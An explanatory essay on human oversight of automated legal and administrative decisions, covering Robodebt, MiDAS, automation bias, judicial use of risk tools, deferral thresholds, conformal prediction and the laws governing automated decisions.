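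If Mia had repaid her false debt, she could take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment that might bring her more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The court expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the rest by July 2028. A later AAP News article, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, gave the date as the end of 2026.

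SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements. But the government had never collected most of those debts. Its refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, not counting its own administrative costs. It had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could find that someone had committed fraud without any official seeing the case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court case, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through could seem to have hidden income. They alleged that it then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire,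 often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to answer within ten days as grounds for finding fraud.

The penalty was four times the disputed benefits. Someone whom MiDAS accused of wrongly taking $3,000 would therefore owe $15,000, plus interest.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period and published the results in 2017:

| Source of the fraud finding | Cases | Wrong |
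|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when a person had some part in the decision. The agency hadn't assigned cases to the two groups at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the cases. Even if human involvement explained the whole gap, it did not reliably protect people from false accusations, because 44% of the fraud findings involving a person were still wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

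### What these failures show about modern AI

Neither failure involved anything like a modern language model. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's finding that Robodebt followed fixed rules and couldn't depart from "specific and defined action". Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division.

A language model with access to Mia's file might well have flagged that she could have earned the whole A$26,000 before she claimed anything. It could have prompted her for the date the job ended. Robodebt and MiDAS are therefore poor evidence that modern AI would decide such cases badly. But a model instructed to treat averaged income as proof could have produced the same debts with a more persuasive letter, and the officials who approved averaging would have written the instructions.

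The two systems do show how much damage a decision made without human help can do when an agency repeats it. A mistake in a national program, or in a language model that replaced it, affects everyone whose case resembles Mia's, whereas one officer's misunderstanding of the income rules affects only that officer's cases.

Robodebt also raises a problem for Celona and colleagues, who consider AI superior to human oversight for routine, well-understood decisions. Its decisions seemed to fit that description because the rule was clear and the arithmetic was easy, but the department didn't know what people had earned in each fortnight. A decision can look routine because an agency has ignored what it doesn't know, so someone has to check that the facts are as certain as the program requires.

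### Automation bias and its opposite

Suppose the department had kept an officer, Dan, to approve each debt. The program has been right in the last fifty cases he checked. When Mia's case appears with a debt of A$5,850, he clicks "approve" without opening the payslips in her file. This is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Automation bias can badly affect professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong.

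A reviewer can also reject good advice. Suppose a program decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and three people review its decisions. Dan approves almost everything, Ella checks carefully, and Frank trusts his own judgement too much.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Dan | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Ella | 60 | 18 | 58 |
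| Frank | 60 | 90 | 130 |

Frank finds as many of the program's mistakes as Ella does, but he leaves more mistakes than if nobody had reviewed the cases. In general, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

where *e* is the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns. With a program that is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If the program is wrong only 1% of the time, the figure rises to 99 times. The better AI becomes, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by checking individual cases.

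This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A false accusation of fraud usually does more harm than a missed overpayment, so an agency might accept a few more missed overpayments to prevent one false accusation. The calculation also leaves out what reviewers can learn by comparing cases. An officer who sees ten people like Mia in a week may realise that the rule is wrong, and fixing it would prevent far more mistakes than overturning ten debts would correct.

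### What judges do with AI recommendations

The best evidence on legal decisions comes from studies of US judges who see a statistical estimate of a defendant's risk before they decide on bail or a sentence. In their 2026 review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these estimates have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and they found no sign that judges rely on the estimates too much.

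In a randomised bail trial in Dane County, judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But they made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't see the recommendations, both in releasing people who reoffended and in being too strict with people who didn't.

The 70% figure is weak evidence of influence, because a judge who never saw a recommendation would often have made the same decision. The lack of improvement also does not mean that the judges handled the advice badly, since the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge and there was little to gain from following them. The judges may have protected defendants from some of the tool's mistakes by ignoring it.

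Weaker studies suggest larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis that combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools. If courts had been jailing 40% of defendants, that would reduce the share to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk tool may already be trying to jail fewer people, and researchers would then attribute the effect of that policy to the tool.

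Judges also override recommendations often, and how well they do it varies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in which some of 62 bail judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended and others made worse ones. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the judges who did better than the algorithm used it well. They were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address did little to predict misconduct.

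Some overrides may make decisions less fair. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in 2024 that Virginia judges tended to depart from a sentencing tool's advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences. They also found that the tool's influence declined over time. At least for this tool, that counts against the fear that judges gradually stop using their own judgment once they have a machine to rely on.

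Experiments with members of the public have had similar results. In a 2019 study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their forecasts in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 study, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's advice made more accurate forecasts than people who didn't, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone.

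Judges may not treat language models the way they treat risk tools. A risk tool gives a judge a score or a short recommendation, while a language model can give her a complete draft with reasons. If she disagrees with the draft, she has to write a new decision herself, which is much more work than approving it. This could make automation bias more common. Risk tools also forecast a defendant's behaviour, whereas a draft judgment already contains the choice the judge is supposed to make.

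### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies requiring some form of human oversight. Some prohibited decisions without human involvement, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

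Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require, because they often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong. Second, and as a result, promising the public that a person checks every decision makes flawed systems seem legitimate, so agencies can more easily defend systems that nobody should be using. The promise can also shift the blame for mistakes from the people who chose a system to the officials who have to use it.

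The Australian case fits this argument. If the department had answered its critics by having an officer approve every averaged debt, the officers would still have applied an unlawful rule to people like Mia. The change would have protected the scheme more than it protected her, because ministers could have said that a trained official had checked each case.

Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The first step alone might have stopped Robodebt, since nobody could have explained how a person's annual income proves what they earned in a particular fortnight.

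The evidence on judges only partly supports Green. Judges don't generally accept whatever a risk tool recommends, so automation bias may be less of a problem in courts than he suggests. But his main point doesn't depend on automation bias, because judges who overrule good advice for bad reasons also fail to provide the protection that a policy promises. Michigan's error rate was lower in cases with human involvement, which is a reason to be cautious about removing people, and Green doesn't propose that agencies simply remove them.

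### A judge with 1,000 machine decisions

Writing as a judge, Vos argues that if a judge receives 1,000 decisions from a machine, economic and time pressures will inevitably lead the judge to approve them. He finds it hard to distinguish decisions that AI makes from those it merely assists, because AI can advise judges much faster than they can check the advice.

A judge who spent 30 minutes reviewing each AI-drafted decision would need 500 hours, or about twelve weeks of full-time work, to review 1,000 of them. At 3 minutes each, she would need 50 hours. A court that introduced AI to clear its backlog would want her to finish in a week or so, and in 3 minutes she could read a short draft but not the evidence behind it.

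Vos may go too far in calling approval inevitable. The judges in the bail studies were also busy, yet they kept overruling the recommendations. But they had to decide each case themselves, and the recommendation was one more thing to read. A judge whose job is to approve drafts has no decision of her own to compare them with. The danger Vos describes therefore depends on how a court organises the work, which the court can change.

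For some disputes, human review isn't worth its cost. Vos mentions that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. Reviewing each of those 54 million for even 3 minutes would take 2.7 million hours, and many of the disputes presumably concern small sums.

### Deciding before seeing the output

One way to prevent automation bias is to have reviewers reach their own view first. Dan would work out from the file what Mia owed and record the figure before seeing the program's A$5,850. His own figure would be zero, so he couldn't approve the debt without noticing the discrepancy.

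In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that make people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion, including one in which they answer before seeing the suggestion. The task was to make meals healthier. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, they still accepted some, and they liked the most effective designs least.

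Answering first may also make people stick to their answer even when the machine is right. The participants who changed only 7% of their forecasts may have done this. An agency could deal with this problem by sending any case where the officer and the program disagree to a second officer, who wouldn't know which answer was the program's.

The main drawback of this method is that it saves no time, because the reviewer decides every case from the beginning. An agency might therefore use it for a random 50 of every 1,000 cases and let reviewers see the program's answer in the rest. Choosing cases for review by their risk or difficulty is a separate problem.

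### Time and authority to overrule

Reviewers also need enough time, and Robodebt's designers wanted to save that time. If each of the 783,000 planned reviews had taken an officer two hours, the department would have needed about 920 full-time officers, compared with about 24 for the old programme of 20,000 reviews. Most of the expected savings depended on not hiring those officers, so promising careful review of every case would have conflicted with the budget.

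An agency that can't afford proper reviews can handle fewer cases, as the department did for years. Some real overpayments then go unrecovered. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because officers had already investigated the 20,000 most suspicious files from each year, and the inquiry thought those had probably yielded most of the money.

More time would not have helped an officer much if they had to accept averaged income as proof. Mia's reviewer would have needed permission to cancel the debt, the power to ask her employer for payslips, and managers who didn't treat every cancelled debt as a lost saving.

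A reviewer who can cancel a debt only in the case under review can leave the faulty method in use for everyone else. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in many cases while Robodebt was running. Its decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. Most people in Mia's position never appealed, and many didn't understand how the department had calculated their debt.

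To close this gap, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies bring tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions to the attention of senior officials, and that they give front-line staff a way to report problems with a new program. These measures would let one successful appeal, or one officer's objection, lead to a change in the rule. They might not have stopped Robodebt, since officials had received legal warnings from the start, but they would have made the warnings harder to ignore.

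### Auditing the reviewers

An agency can easily record how often its reviewers overturn the program's decisions, but the rate is hard to interpret. If reviewers overturn 1% of decisions, the program may be very accurate, or the reviewers may not be reading the files. If they overturn 30%, as the Dane County judges did, they may be correcting the program's mistakes or overturning decisions that were correct.

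A better audit measures *c*, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn, and *w*, the share of right decisions that they overturn. Experienced officers could establish the correct answer in 100 cases. The agency could then mix these cases into reviewers' ordinary work, with a wrong recommendation in 50 and a right one in the other 50. If Dan approved 45 of the wrong recommendations, his managers would know that his review caught few errors. Reviewers should know that they are being tested this way, and the agency must ensure that no test decision reaches a real person.

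The agency should also compare reviewers. If one officer overturns 8% of the program's decisions and another overturns 0.5% in similar cases, at least one of them is probably doing the job badly. The agency could use the same records to check whether officers overrule the program more often for some groups than for others, as Virginia's judges did. Time records would be useful too, because an officer who approves a 40-page file in 20 seconds can't have read it.

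The commission also recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. It wanted a body with the power to audit the decisions for technical quality, fairness and ease of use.

An outside audit can still miss the main problem if it checks only whether a program follows its rules. When Glenn examined Robodebt in 2017, he concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. He recommended clearer letters and more help for vulnerable people, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years. The program was following its rules, but the rules were unlawful. The department responsible for the policy had first sent Glenn a legal opinion that supported averaging, without the 2014 advice that cast doubt on it. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials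 gave it to him with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. An auditor therefore needs the power to obtain an agency's legal advice as well as its code, and has to check whether a rule is lawful before measuring how accurately anyone applies it.

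## How a system can pass doubtful cases to a person

When nobody has time to review every decision, someone has to choose which cases a person will see. A random sample is good for measuring mistakes, but most of its cases will be easy. Celona and colleagues propose a system that decides ordinary cases alone and passes the doubtful ones to a person, a transfer known as a handoff.

### The proposed design

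People first set the alternatives, information and preferences, which Celona and colleagues call the decision basis. Within those limits, the system chooses and acts without asking a person. When a case falls outside them, the system alerts an operator, waits for the operator to take over, and gives up control. The operator doesn't have to watch the system all day.

Debt claims are a natural place to try a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, because there are so many of them. The county courts of England and Wales received 571,250 new claims from April to June 2026, the most since quarterly figures began in 2009, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that 85% of new claims in the last quarter of 2025 were money claims.

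Suppose an electricity company has 10,000 unpaid bills a month, averaging $600. Its managers allow a system to send reminders, offer instalments, write off debts or sue, and they supply the cost of each step. Celona and colleagues suggest several exit conditions, which are events that trigger a handoff:

| Exit condition | Example from the unpaid bills |
|---|---|
| Confidence below a set minimum | The model is only 70% sure that the customer owes the money |
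| Data that have changed or fail quality checks | Disputed bills jump from 3% to 9% in a week, perhaps because of faulty meters |
| A choice that people have reserved | The best-valued option is to sue a customer who depends on medical equipment at home |
| A path that the designers expected to be rare | The customer has died, and two relatives each say the other should pay |

The alerts have three levels. "Concern" means that one or more results fell below the minimum confidence, or that the data is drifting. "Alarm" means that the system is repeatedly working at or beyond the edge of its expected range and may be malfunctioning. "Emergency" means that it has entered a prohibited range, for example by suing customers who have already paid, and someone must step in immediately.

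The operator, Nadia, can respond in three ways. She can let the system continue and save reports on the unusual cases. She can let it continue but take over certain decisions, such as whether to sue. Or she can put it on standby and control every action herself.

Before the system regains full autonomy, someone has to check that its predictions are back within the confidence limits, that the decision basis still suits the cases in the saved reports, and that its actions work, which here might mean that letters reach the right addresses. Nadia may then restore predictions first, then recommendations, and finally decisions without her. While the system only recommends, she can compare its recommendations with her own choices before she lets it act.

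Celona and colleagues report no test of this design and don't say how to set the minimum confidence. Their system keeps control until the operator confirms the handoff, which makes sense for a moving car but less sense for a lawsuit. A debt claim can usually wait, so the company should have its system stop work on a case as soon as it sends the alert, unless a court deadline is close.

### When a review is worth its cost

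The standard rule for setting the minimum confidence comes from Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, a paper about pattern recognition. Applied to a legal decision, it says to refer a case if

*p* > *r* / *L*

where *p* is the chance that the system's decision is wrong, *r* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of a wrong decision. If a wrong decision costs $20,000 and a review costs $1,000, the threshold is 5%. At that point, deciding alone costs 5% of $20,000 on average, which is the same $1,000 as a review.

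*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold a case is on, not the exact probability of error. A case with a 1% chance of error and one with a 4% chance get the same treatment if both are on the same side.

The 5% figure assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers make the wrong decision in a share *q* of cases, the rule becomes

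*p* > *r* / *L* + *q*

If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, a review costs $1,000 plus 10% of $20,000, or $3,000, and the threshold rises to 15%. This agrees with the general rule in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that a system should pass a case on only if the expected reduction in errors is worth more than the cost of asking.

The rule has to use the reviewer's error rate for the case at hand, because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too. If the system has a 30% chance of being wrong and the reviewer a 28% chance, a $1,000 review reduces the expected loss from errors by only $400. Reviewers' reliability can also change over time, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to allow for this. If overworked reviewers started deciding wrongly 20% of the time, the threshold would rise to 25%. The company would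 then refer fewer cases, although it might do better to give its reviewers more time.

### Confident mistakes

The rule fails when the model's confidence is wrong. Suppose the model states 96% confidence in 100 unfamiliar cases but is right in only 85 of them. The stated chance of error is 4%, below the 5% threshold, so the system keeps all 100. Its 15 mistakes cost $300,000, while perfect reviewers would have cost $100,000. Misplaced confidence does less harm when the reviewers also make mistakes. If they were wrong 10% of the time, their fees and mistakes would also have cost $300,000.

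*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer, which worked better on satellite-style images. The electricity company could likewise demand more confidence before suing than before writing off a debt.

New law is a likely source of confident mistakes. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity 60 short scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. ChatGPT was right in 88% of them, Perplexity in 77% and Meta AI in 68%. On the ten scenarios about a 2018 reform and related changes, they got 70%, 60% and 50% right, but their average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4. All 19 of Meta AI's mistakes across the 60 scenarios came with a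 confidence of at least 9, so a rule that sent every answer scored below 9 to a person would have caught none of them.

Ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate. The prompt also told the models to answer definitively as a senior judge, which may have raised their confidence. One question was unsettled because India's Supreme Court had recalled its earlier ruling on whether the reform applied to existing contracts. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and gave its answer a 10.

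There may be better ways to measure a model's confidence than asking it how sure it is. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared several methods on programming and other non-legal tasks. Of the tenth of answers that its own method rated most reliable, 98% were right, compared with 90% when models stated their confidence in words. Dropping the tenth rated least reliable raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average.

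The exit condition for rare paths offers some protection here, because it needn't depend on the model's confidence. The company could refer every claim that involves a law less than two years old, or every case with fewer than 20 close matches in its files.

### Models that can decline to answer

Researchers have begun to test whether legal models decline to answer when they should. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave ten models 5,314 passages from US court opinions that cited an earlier case. Each model had to choose which of five options stated what the earlier court had held, or answer that none did. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir had replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case. Four of the ten models were "decision models", a type released since September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

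| Model | Type | Picked an option when none was right | Declined when the right option was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary language model | 38% | 4% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary language model | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ordinary language model | 81% | 3% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it declined about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Gemini was nearly as cautious, with far fewer needless refusals. Demir tested mostly cheap models at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do better.

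Gemini alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4%. But needless reviews, where a person had to check a passage although the right option was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. When a wrong citation was counted as ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. It also sent more than half of the passages to a person, so a firm using it would still have to do much of the work itself.

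### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the model's past mistakes, without assuming that its stated probabilities are accurate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the usual version. For the electricity company, it could work like this:

1. The company takes 99 finished cases that the model didn't train on. It gives each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model had assigned to the true answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
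2. It sorts the scores. To include the true answer 90% of the time, it takes the score in position 0.9 × (99 + 1), the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.7.
3. For a new case, it keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%.
4. If only one answer remains, the system acts on it. If both "owes the money" and "doesn't owe it" remain, the case goes to Nadia.

If the system finds an 80% chance that the customer owes the money, it keeps only that answer, but at 60% it keeps both "owes" and "does not owe". If new cases resemble the old ones, the answers it keeps will include the correct one at least 90% of the time.

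That guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits errors across all cases rather than among the answers the system gives. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes this difference. In 1,000 cases, the 90% guarantee allows about 100 mistakes. A case where the system keeps both answers can't count as a mistake, so all 100 would be among the cases it decides alone. If it decides 400, a quarter of those decisions could be wrong.

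Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used this method to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. In a sample of 200 cases, half of them violations, Claude Opus 4.8 decided 51% alone and GPT-5.5 decided 59%, with a 90% guarantee. Each model's wrong decisions made up 7.3% of all cases, or 12% to 14% of the cases it decided alone.

Saka then built a more cautious system, with separate thresholds for each result and a limit on errors among the cases it decided. On 1,000 cases, it decided 14% alone and got 96.8% of those right. A court using it would have about 860 cases left for people to decide and about five unnoticed mistakes. The accuracy is less impressive because the Court had found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have been right that often. The system also seems to have used word frequencies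 rather than a language model. For the rarer result, no violation, errors exceeded the limit in 46% of trials, although the method should have kept this to 5%. Saka works for a legal AI company, but reports this failure openly.

An earlier study of the same court, *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), found that larger models tended to be more overconfident than smaller versions. Those models are now old, and neither study shows how well a system would do with facts available before the ruling.

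The guarantee also requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have come in any order. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, write that this condition is hard to verify and often fails in practice. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) reports that methods set to include the right answer 90% of the time did so only 68% and 64% of the time on image data that differed from the original images. A new consumer law or a batch of faulty meters could have a similar effect on the electricity company's cases.

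Barber and colleagues reduce this loss by giving recent cases more weight. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, a long history counts for about as much as 100 recent cases. The threshold then adapts as results under the new law arrive. Until the first results arrive, the company needs a rule that sends cases under that law to a person.

Nadia also needs more than a message that both answers are possible. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the best way for a person to use such a set of answers remains undefined. Saka recommends showing the reviewer which facts supported each answer, so she would at least know where to start reading.

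### Who sets the costs

The threshold depends on the cost of a wrong decision, and people can disagree about that cost. Suppose the company wrongly sues Rosa, who moved out before the bill began. The company loses $200 in fees and staff time, and Rosa loses $1,800 through missed work and a damaged credit record. If a review costs $20 and the company counts only its own loss, it will refer cases with more than a 10% chance of error. If it also counts Rosa's loss, the threshold falls to 1%.

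Demir argues that the choice belongs to the lawyer or firm using a tool, not to the company that sells it. This is sensible for a lawyer who checks her own citations, since a court may punish her for a false one. It is less convincing for debt claims, where the person who suffers most of the harm has no say. A court or regulator could reduce the problem by setting a minimum figure for the harm of a wrongful claim.

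Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Courts in England and Wales issued 368,000 civil judgments from April to June 2026, and 94% of them were default judgments, according to the Law Gazette. A court can give a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond, so the judgment doesn't show that the defendant owed the money. A model trained to predict whether the company will get a judgment could be 97% confident about Rosa because most people never reply. Even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated, the system would still sue her without a review. The company would need a model that predicts whether people owe the money, trained on cases that someone had investigated.

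### Who waits

A handoff helps only if someone is free to take the case. Suppose the system refers 500 of the 10,000 bills each month, and the company's reviewers can handle 400. After a year, 1,200 cases are waiting, and a new one takes about three months to reach a reviewer, while customers with ordinary bills get an answer the same day. The company could shorten the queue by raising the threshold from 5% to 10%, but that would mean treating a mistake as half as harmful as before, even though the harm would be the same.

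The US tax agency shows how long people can wait when an automated system sets their cases aside. It processed about 139 million individual returns in the 2026 filing season, most of them automatically and without trouble, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), who heads an independent service for taxpayers within the agency. But its filters suspended more than 14 million returns, and over a million people didn't get their refunds within the normal time. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for the agency to resolve their cases. Staff answered only 19% of calls to the line for people whose returns the agency had stopped for suspected identity theft. The Advocate writes that people who fall outside the standard channels are often elderly, disabled or without a bank account, or speak limited English. These delays came from filters and staffing rather than from a model's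 confidence score, but a system that refers unusual cases to a person would create the same kind of queue.

The same people may have to wait every time, because models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its staff. Applicants from under-represented groups would go through slower and less consistent manual review more often than equally creditworthy applicants from other groups. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination in the UK. They prefer to show staff every prediction, with a warning when it is uncertain, but acknowledge that this may not improve decisions. At the electricity company, showing every prediction might speed up each review, but Rosa would still have to wait for one.

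*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model decline uncertain cases can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as overall accuracy improves. The company would therefore have to compare both mistakes and waiting times across groups.

The company could also make waiting less harmful by freezing late fees and delaying any lawsuit until a person reviews the case. A stronger measure would be to cancel any disputed bill that nobody has reviewed within 60 days. Losing $600 on each cancelled bill would give the company a good reason to hire another reviewer, but some customers would dispute correct bills, hoping to reach the deadline.

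## What the law requires of human decision-makers

The electricity company can't design its system around costs alone, because the law gives people like Rosa some rights against automated decisions. But few laws require a person to judge each case before a decision takes effect. More often, the law makes someone responsible for the result or lets the affected person ask for human review afterwards. The rules are strictest for courts and almost nonexistent for parties deciding what to do about their own disputes.

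### Parties and their lawyers

The American Bar Association's model rule on settlement binds the lawyer and doesn't restrict how the client decides. A company could therefore let an AI agent settle every claim under $5,000, much as it could authorise its lawyer to do so.

The agent's deals would probably bind the company. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Its drafters finished it in 1999, long before language models, and it applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, so a court might still hesitate to enforce an unusual settlement. Judges must also approve some settlements, including those in federal class actions.

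Lawyers have less freedom. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, lets them use generative AI, but they can't leave it to advise clients or negotiate claims on its own. How carefully they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. They must also consult a client about using AI to estimate the outcome of a case if the estimate will influence a significant decision. If the 45% in the supplier's case had come from a language model, the lawyers would have had to tell the company's managers before the managers decided on the $400,000.

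Formal Opinion 512 therefore comes close to the position of Celona and colleagues, but it is based on a lawyer's professional duties rather than on evidence that AI negotiates badly, so better AI wouldn't automatically change it. The opinion is also only advice on how to read the model rules, and each state adopts and enforces its own rules.

In the US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing, including a party without a lawyer, must first make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Vos thinks English lawyers who let false material go out under their own names deserve punishment, whether it came from a trainee or a language model.

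### Legal help from someone who isn't a lawyer

US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice about a particular case. These rules are easiest to enforce against people who pose as lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Business Is Apparently Selling AI-Hallucination-Filled Documents to Unwary Litigants, Court Says* (2026) reports on an Arizona woman suing to stop the foreclosure of her home. According to the federal judge, document preparers who seemed to present themselves as attorneys had used AI to draft her court papers without disclosing it. They also appeared to have taken money she could have put towards her mortgage. One question in Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI is whether a chatbot's developer can break the same rules.

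In England and Wales, anyone can give general legal advice, and so can a chatbot. The law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking for someone in court, for authorised people and firms. A company that wants its software to run other people's lawsuits therefore needs authorisation.

In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder to a small-claims hearing. The regulator wanted to be sure that the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system needs the client's approval for each step, and it can't propose case law, which language models are especially likely to invent. Named solicitors are accountable for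 everything it produces.

The ban on proposing case law is the kind of limit that Celona and colleagues want people to set in advance. The approval rule means the software never decides alone to sue. But a shop owner who has never been to court may approve each step without understanding it, and the accountable solicitors may not have to read every letter. One of the founders checked all the output at first but planned to switch to samples, so most letters would then reach a debtor without a lawyer seeing them.

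### Companies and agencies that decide about individuals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the closest thing to a general ban on unaided decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. In the first two cases, the person can still state their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

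In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid the ban by having an employee sign every decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, called the details a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

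SCHUFA only estimated how likely she was to repay, which is a predictive task. The court treated the estimate as a decision because of how others used it. The same reasoning could apply to legal forecasts. Suppose an insurer buys a program that estimates each claimant's chance of winning, and its staff reject every claim below 30%. A court might find that the program's developer had in effect decided those claims. That finding would be harder to justify if the developer's customers often departed from the forecast, but the court in SCHUFA's case didn't specify how much reliance turns an estimate into a decision.

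Article 22 also affects what people can find out about a decision. In February 2025, the same court ruled on a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria in which an automated credit check had stopped a customer from getting a €10-a-month phone contract. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Such an explanation could have shown Mia, the Australian claimant, that the program had averaged her income.

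The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Vos says in a footnote that Article 22 also applies in the UK, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. Organisations can now generally automate significant decisions about people if they inform each person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

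If the electricity company operates in England, it can probably let its system decide to sue Rosa, as long as she can get a person to review the decision. She may not find out in time to ask for a review, because she has moved and the notice may go to her old address, as some Robodebt letters did. The company has less freedom with the customer who depends on medical equipment at home. If its system uses that customer's health data to decide whether to sue, the company will usually need her explicit consent or meaningful human involvement in the decision.

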